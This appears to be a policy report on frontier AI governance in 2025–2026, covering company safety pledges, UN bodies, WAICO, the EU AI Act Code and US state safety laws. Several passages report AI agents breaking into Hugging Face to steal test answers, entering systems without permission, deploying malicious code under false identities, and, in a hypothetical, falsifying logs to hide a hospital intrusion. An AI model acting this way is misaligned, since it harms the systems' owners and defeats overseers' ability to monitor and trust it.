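Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its own commitments differ most for models that could greatly speed up AI research, which it takes to mean making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, monitor its internal development closely, test its models' behaviour and report publicly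 on the risks.

It still promises to delay such "highly capable" models in some circumstances, but these depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
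| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises would require Anthropic to delay in a close race against even one careless rival. Yet a company has the most to lose by stopping alone in such a race, and a binding promise would make the most difference there.

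Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen". In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added three further reasons:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Even a lengthy laboratory trial left the matter unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
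- Governments had acted slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined its later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent. Instead, it required itself to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress towards them. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and omits information important for judging the danger. These measures give the public more information, but they do not replace the promise to stop.

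In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considered it more honest to abandon the commitment openly than to break it silently later. The Seoul signatories could also change their approaches if they explained why. But their promise to halt made no exception for what rivals might do, and Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and the July 2026 version keeps the section on competitors.

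Other developers have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's policy lets it adjust safeguards in response to competitors' behaviour, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own.

### Did competition defeat the pledges?

Critics argue that competition will weaken voluntary pledges, and Anthropic's own explanation supports that view. In a statement to Business Insider, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. The evidence is strong for the promise to halt, which could make a company lose its lead, and much weaker for less demanding promises. In Wang and colleagues' study, the companies competing hardest at the frontier generally disclosed more than the rest. Competition was also only part of the problem at Anthropic, since ambiguous test results would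 have made its thresholds hard to apply even without a rival.

Companies sometimes restrict a release without having pledged to do so. The Future of Life Institute notes that in the first half of 2026, developers judged some systems too consequential to release without strong restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. This shows that a company may still restrict a release when it sees a specific danger, but it is weaker evidence that a company would stop training while its rivals continued.

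Defenders of the pledges can point out that the number of companies with safety policies grew from three to twelve. Anthropic believes that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and that having to comply pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse. It activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025. This is the best evidence that a pledge changed a company's conduct as well as its written policies, although it comes from the company itself. But companies can also copy bad practice, and one of the Institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

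The pledges also gave outsiders a standard for judging companies. They gave lawmakers a promise to hold Google to, and Wang and colleagues something to score. Google added information to its model card after the criticism, though it is unclear whether the criticism was the reason. But poor grades in December 2025 did not prevent most companies' scores from falling by July, and a company that controls its own threshold can change it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

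The pledges' most lasting achievement may be that they supplied material for legislation. Anthropic credits the early policies with helping to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. SB 53 supports that claim, since it requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, much as companies promised at Seoul. Such a law can stop a company from quietly ignoring its policy, but if the company writes the policy itself, the law does not necessarily restore the promise to halt.

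## Summits and United Nations bodies, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the summits that had produced the first pledges shifted away from catastrophic risk, just as the United Nations was taking up AI more seriously. The agreements became broader and weaker as many more countries took part than the 28 that had signed at Bletchley. Governments also began to argue openly about whether international bodies should make rules for AI.

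### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It dropped "safety" from the title in favour of "AI Action Summit" and gave much of the programme to investment, jobs and energy use. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the European Union.

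About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement of the Paris summit. They wanted AI to be open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, and hoped to keep a few companies from dominating the market. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by the Paris summit, but the statement contains none. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

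The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Redrafting the statement would probably not have won over both governments, because Britain wanted more substance and the United States opposed the regulation that a stronger text might have encouraged.

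### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit, and 88 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration. This time they included the United States and the United Kingdom, as well as China. The declaration is voluntary. Trustworthy AI is one of its seven themes, which also include skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and access to computing power. Governments also backed a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that countries can choose to use.

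At the summit, American frontier developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their models, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to test their models better in different languages and cultural settings. This second promise is somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk, because researchers have got around models' safeguards by translating dangerous requests into less widely spoken languages. Neither promise would prevent a company from releasing a model that crossed the thresholds in its own safety policy.

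The United States signed the declaration without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. At the same event, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate on AI. The declaration avoided the disagreement by leaving out anything that would restrict a developer.

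### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had agreed on both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. A UN summary of a Security Council meeting in December 2024 records a call to set them up swiftly.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. It has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the separate *International AI Safety Report*. The panel's job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual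 report, which the General Assembly wanted to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel cannot inspect developers or compel them to hand over information.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This objection is hard to reconcile with the panel's powers, which are limited to writing reports. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, since many compare the panel to the UN's climate panel, which has supplied the scientific basis for decades of treaty negotiations.

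The dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners exchange views. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched it in New York in September 2025, during a series of meetings that *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes as a major effort to assess AI and consider curbs on it. It held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Under the resolution that created the dialogue, the Geneva session leads to a summary by the co-chairs, which no government has to accept. The co-chairs consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities only around the second session, and these understandings then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

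Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, called the creation of the two bodies "a symbolic triumph", though she expected them to be mostly powerless in practice. The best argument for them is that almost every country has a seat, while the International Network of AI safety institutes and the G7 leave most of the world out. A government with no experts of its own can at least draw on the panel's. But both bodies are limited to civilian uses of AI, so neither can deal with its use in weapons.

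### The Security Council hears from the companies

The Security Council handles questions of war and peace and is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every country. A resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, votes against it. At a Council debate in September 2025, Guterres warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation and urged governments not to leave critical decisions to machines, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

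France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting because of what AI agents had done over the summer. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). OpenAI's escaped agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot wrote that both companies had promised to make their models more secure, and that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

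Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Council along with Bengio, and all four wanted governments to be more involved. Amodei said AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, and that no leader, company or nation could manage it alone. Altman said labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves, and that governments would have to cooperate, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

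Bengio put more of the blame on the companies. He said they admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks, yet offered no convincing technical solutions. He rejected their argument that competition trapped them, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He wanted governments to require frontier AI developers to get a licence. His argument and the companies' are closer than they sound, because in a prisoner's dilemma each player can hold back but does worse by doing so alone. A licensing requirement would change that only if it also applied to rivals, and the companies' most important rivals are in another country.

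Delangue said Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and had chosen a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. His account complicated the case for tighter control. Attackers and victims may need to analyse the same malicious code, so safeguards that stop a model from helping an attacker can also stop it from helping a victim.

The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the ambassadors mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. The United States rejected international controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising a collective defence.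 He wanted neither too much regulation nor too little, and argued that a technology that affects war and sovereignty is "squarely within the purview of the Council".

On the day of the meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. According to The News International, the government learned of it only months later. It happened during a company test, and Australia had no say in how the American company ran the test.

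The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote on any measure. Barrot called it the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible". His claim that the effort is irreversible is a hope, because the United States opposes international controls and can use its veto to stop the Council from imposing them.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

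Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is independent of the UN. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026), published by China's state news agency, describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

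In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, and by then 38 countries counted as founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building the abilities of developing countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI among the official objectives. So far, WAICO seems more focused on spreading AI than on restraining it.

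The organization has a Council of its member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide. They try to reach consensus and, if every effort fails, decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees a potential problem in this because nobody knows when the remaining signatories will ratify. The table shows how few countries could be enough to make a decision, assuming the smallest permitted attendance and that everyone present votes.

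| Members | Must be present | Votes needed without consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

(Magliveras gives 13 votes for 29 members, but 13 is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.) If the organisation had only three members, China and one other country could settle its working rules before most founders had joined. Later members might be able to change those rules, but they would need a two-thirds majority if any member objected.

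WAICO's supporters can reply that somebody has to start, and that most of its founders had little influence at the G7 or in the network of AI safety institutes. Its main weakness for preventing a catastrophe is that the United States, whose companies train many of the most capable models, has not joined.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, give some idea of how long a broad agreement on AI could take. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, but its resolutions are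 not binding. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts keep to their timetable, governments will have a draft 15 years after they began talks, and ratification could take years more.

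This problem is arguably the easier one in some ways, because it concerns a class of weapon, and armies have long experience of agreeing limits on weapons. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* criticizes the UN more broadly, saying that many of its procedures date from "an era of telegrams". Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a text that described dangerous models in terms of today's tests could be out of date before governments had signed it.

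Slow talks may still lead to agreement. The powers that resisted an agreement on autonomous weapons expected to gain from having them, but no government would gain from losing control of its own AI. Loss of control is therefore closer to the trust dilemma than to the prisoner's dilemma, at least for a government that takes the risk seriously. The Geneva decision also shows that countries will sometimes start drafting before agreeing whether the result will be binding.

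### Where should the rules be made?

The American position on international AI governance has hardened since 2024. In July of that year the General Assembly adopted a resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which China had proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. China Daily reported that Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later spoke in favour of it. But in September 2025 Kratsios, speaking for the Trump administration, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", and he put his trust in the independence and sovereignty of nations.

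There is a reasonable case for this view. International rules would be slow to write and correct, and they would most constrain the country with the most frontier developers. Rivals would help draft the rules and might then break them in secret. Voters can also remove a government that regulates badly, but they can't remove a UN body. The administration rejects a forum in which many countries could make rules for American companies, but it is still willing to talk to other countries. The day after the Security Council meeting, Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington, and ABC News reports that the two governments set up a channel for discussing AI risks.

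The harm may spread beyond the country that makes the rules. Australia could not have protected its website by regulating its own developers, because the agent came from an American developer. If American regulation is too weak, people in other countries suffer some of the harm, though they never voted for anyone responsible.

China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu repeated this in a debate on 24 November 2026. In September he had called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border coordination on AI's risks, and for people to keep the final decision in military uses, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Rules made in a forum where every country has a seat have more legitimacy than those made by a handful of rich countries, and countries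 that did not help write them have fewer excuses to ignore them.

China also has interests of its own. In the same speeches Fu objected to exclusive "small circles", technological barriers and overly broad ideas of national security, which are familiar Chinese complaints about American export controls on advanced chips. A Chinese position paper to another UN body in July 2026 called for "equal AI sovereignty", according to the state-run Global Times (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*). Governments can invoke sovereignty to defend a poor country's right to choose its own technology or, just as easily, to keep foreign inspectors out of a data centre. China supports the UN as the main channel, but it has also founded a separate organisation in Shanghai.

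Many smaller states have a more immediate concern than superintelligence: having neither the technology nor a say in its rules. This is why access takes up so much of the New Delhi declaration and WAICO's programme. These states are also exposed to the dangers of AI, since a government with few cybersecurity experts is an easier target for an AI-assisted attack and would have more trouble recovering from one.

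Their two demands can conflict. The cheapest way to give poor countries access to advanced AI is for developers to publish model weights, which anyone can download and adapt. China has urged the Security Council's members to encourage open-source cooperation. But developers cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. For most models, the benefits of wider access may outweigh these risks. But if a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the countries that gained access would share the risk with everyone else. A compromise would be to provide the most dangerous models only as a monitored service, but the company running the service and the government regulating that company would then decide who may use it.

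## Laws that bind AI developers, 2025 and 2026

The European Union and three American states have turned parts of the earlier pledges into law. These laws require the largest developers to write a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents, but mostly let each company decide how much risk is too much. China also has binding rules for AI models, though these deal mainly with illegal or politically sensitive output.

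### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. It places its strictest requirements on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

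The Act leaves open how to test a model and when a risk is too high. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice that fills in much of the detail. A company can sign the Code to show that it complies with the Act, or show it some other way. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer takes these steps before it releases a model:

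1. It writes a safety policy that divides each major risk into measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also estimates when a future model will go beyond the highest level so far.
2. It considers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
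3. It tests the model and has qualified outsiders test it too, unless the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe, or the company has searched for such outsiders and found none.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people get around the safeguards. It continues to develop, release or use the model only if they are.
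5. It sends a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The fourth step closely resembles the promise to halt that companies made in Seoul, and it makes no exception based on competitors' actions. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, so on paper it accepted a stricter rule in Europe than the one it adopted itself in February 2026. Developers still set their own levels but must now justify them to a regulator that can demand changes.

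The security requirements are more modest. Signatories must protect their models against insiders and criminal hackers. The Code describes the hackers as a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Signatories have to plan for a foreign intelligence service only if they expect one to be a threat.

### Who signed the Code

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI accepted all three chapters, which also cover transparency and copyright. In return, signatories get a clearer idea of how to comply and, the Commission says, more trust from regulators.

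xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, Outlook Business (2025) reported. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the Act. The European Commission's list of signatories includes neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek. None of these companies escapes the Act by staying out of the Code. If they offer a covered model in the EU, they must demonstrate compliance by other means.

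Mistral signed the whole Code but had still not published the safety policy it promised in Seoul. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office their full policy, but to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce a risk. A company can therefore comply with the Code while publishing little about its policy.

### What the AI Office can enforce

In the first year, the AI Office could do little more than talk to developers. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face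 a fine of up to €600 million, and losing the European market might cost it more.

The Office still prefers technical discussions with developers, which it calls a "first tool of choice", and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. This makes sense while companies cooperate and nobody is sure what good practice looks like. But the Office also has few staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the total at 145, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety team alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

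Several campaign groups urged the European Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of them, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", and that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Those companies are mostly American, which makes a large fine politically awkward. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump said Europe would pay "a very big price".

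The EU AI Office has sources of information beyond what developers choose to tell it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers, another for businesses that build products on someone else's model, and a panel of 60 independent experts. The EU has been working to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

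### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first American state to act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and comply with a safety policy. The policy must explain the company's thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects model weights. A company can weaken its policy, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

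SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. Companies may not punish staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident also breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

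New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and lawmakers negotiated some stronger terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The negotiated version omitted the ban, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

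The final version still goes further than California's in some respects. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. It creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. They must also file a statement identifying their main owners before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

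Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third state law on 6 July 2026. It has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law, but also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety policy and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

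The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

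An audit would make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but the auditor checks compliance and does not decide whether the policy is strict enough, so a company with a very lenient threshold could pass every year. New York may follow Illinois. In May 2026 the sponsor of the RAISE Act introduced *S. 10373* (2026), a New York State Senate bill that would require outside verification.

### China's binding rules

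China's main rules for AI models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion. The government can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, whereas California and New York do not require approval before release.

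The assessments concentrate on political content, discrimination, privacy and other people's rights. A model could pass them without anyone testing whether it would help a novice make a pathogen or try to evade its developer's control. The Interim Measures also exempt research and products not offered to the public in China, so they do not cover much of what could go wrong inside a developer.

Chinese policy documents discuss catastrophic risk more than these rules do. In September 2025 a standards committee published version 2.0 of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no threshold for dangerous models.

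China is stricter about reporting. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a relatively major cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. These rules cover AI-assisted intrusions that do enough damage, but they don't cover a model deceiving its developer if no harm results.

### One incident under several laws

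A hypothetical American developer has annual revenue of about €20 billion and sells its newest model in Europe and in all three states. One Monday in March 2028, when all these laws will be in force, its staff find that an agent running on the model inside the company has falsified its activity logs. Over the weekend, the agent broke into the network of a hospital group with sites in Chicago and Brussels to use its computers. The intrusion has disabled equipment that monitors patients, which has not yet killed anyone but might.

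| Law | Whom the company must tell | Deadline | Largest fine for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three state laws | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours, because lives are in danger | As for each state below |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
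| EU | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible, otherwise 5 | €600 million |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million |

The European deadlines come from the Code, so they apply to signatories. After the initial report, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that had not signed would have to report "without undue delay", which is more open to dispute. A Chinese developer that had a similar incident in its own network in China would probably have had only a few hours to report it.

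The American deadlines apply only if this is a "critical safety incident". It probably is, because the three states' definitions include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent had left its logs alone and broken into a bookshop's systems, the company would probably have nothing to report in America. The state laws count a stolen model or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, whereas a serious cyberattack is enough to require a report in Europe.

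This gap matters because real incidents have tended not to injure people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the known harm was to computer systems. Whether SB 53 required a report would depend largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much catastrophic risk that deception showed. OpenAI would have been the first to judge this.

If the imagined company says nothing, the three states could together fine it $3 million for a first failure to report, roughly 0.015% of its revenue. Such a fine would hardly deter a company that expected to lose customers if the news came out. The possible European fine is about 200 times larger. But before fining the company, a regulator would have to learn of the incident, most likely from an employee, the hospital or the press. The Illinois auditor might also notice that the company had not followed its own procedure for incidents.

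Even if the company reports on time, the public may learn little. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even lawmakers may see versions with trade secrets removed. The state will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Secrecy has some justification, since a full report could show attackers how to repeat the incident, but it also makes it harder for other developers to learn that their agents might do the same.

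### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Under the US doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump instead issued an executive order aimed at states that regulate AI. The order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, about a week later.

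An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one. Opponents blocked a federal AI bill in September 2026, and in early December companies still had to prepare for the New York and Illinois deadlines. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a future act of Congress could quickly remove the duties California imposes.

Developers have good reasons to want one national standard. They release the same model everywhere, and each state could define an incident differently. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that no state can match. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on the state safety laws, with CAISI as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026).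 OpenAI wrote that elected governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules.

But a national standard could be weak, or the federal government could pre-empt state laws without setting one. The states' case for acting first is that Congress has had years to pass a law, while the models have kept improving. Dougherty (2026) reports that supporters of the Illinois law call it part of a state-driven national standard, and that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to give up that much business or build a less safe model for the rest of the country.

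Lawyers disagree about how serious the inconsistency is. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the state laws an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. For catastrophic risk, the second description is more accurate, because the three laws share most of their definitions and nearly all the required contents of a safety policy. CIO Dive reported that in May 2026 OpenAI released a single governance framework to address both SB 53 and the EU's Code. The state laws differ mainly in deadlines, fees and audits, and a company can handle most of these differences by meeting the strictest requirement.

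The states also allow federal rules to replace some of their own. New York, like California, can accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if it is at least as strict, but requires a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes comparable independent audits. These clauses would spare companies from doing the same work twice without accepting weaker federal requirements as a substitute.

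### Do the rules protect large developers?

Some critics suspect that leading developers support regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and in October 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.025% for one earning $20 billion.

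Anthropic replied that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and the exemption does cover the expensive duties. An exempt start-up that trains a frontier model in California has to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but it does not need a full safety policy. In Illinois it would not need an auditor either. Route Fifty reports that powerful developers pressed for the changes that weakened SB 53, which also counts against the theory, at least in America, that they want regulation to burden competitors. However, a company just above the revenue line still pays a larger share of its revenue to comply than OpenAI or Google, and may have less money for safety research as a result.

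The criticism is stronger in Europe, where the duties for models with systemic risk apply regardless of a company's revenue and the compute threshold is lower. The chairs who oversaw the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports, which reduces but does not eliminate their costs.

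Exempting small companies carries a risk, because a start-up's model could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, but they left that problem to a future law.

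## Government testing of models and disputes over who decides, 2024 to 2026

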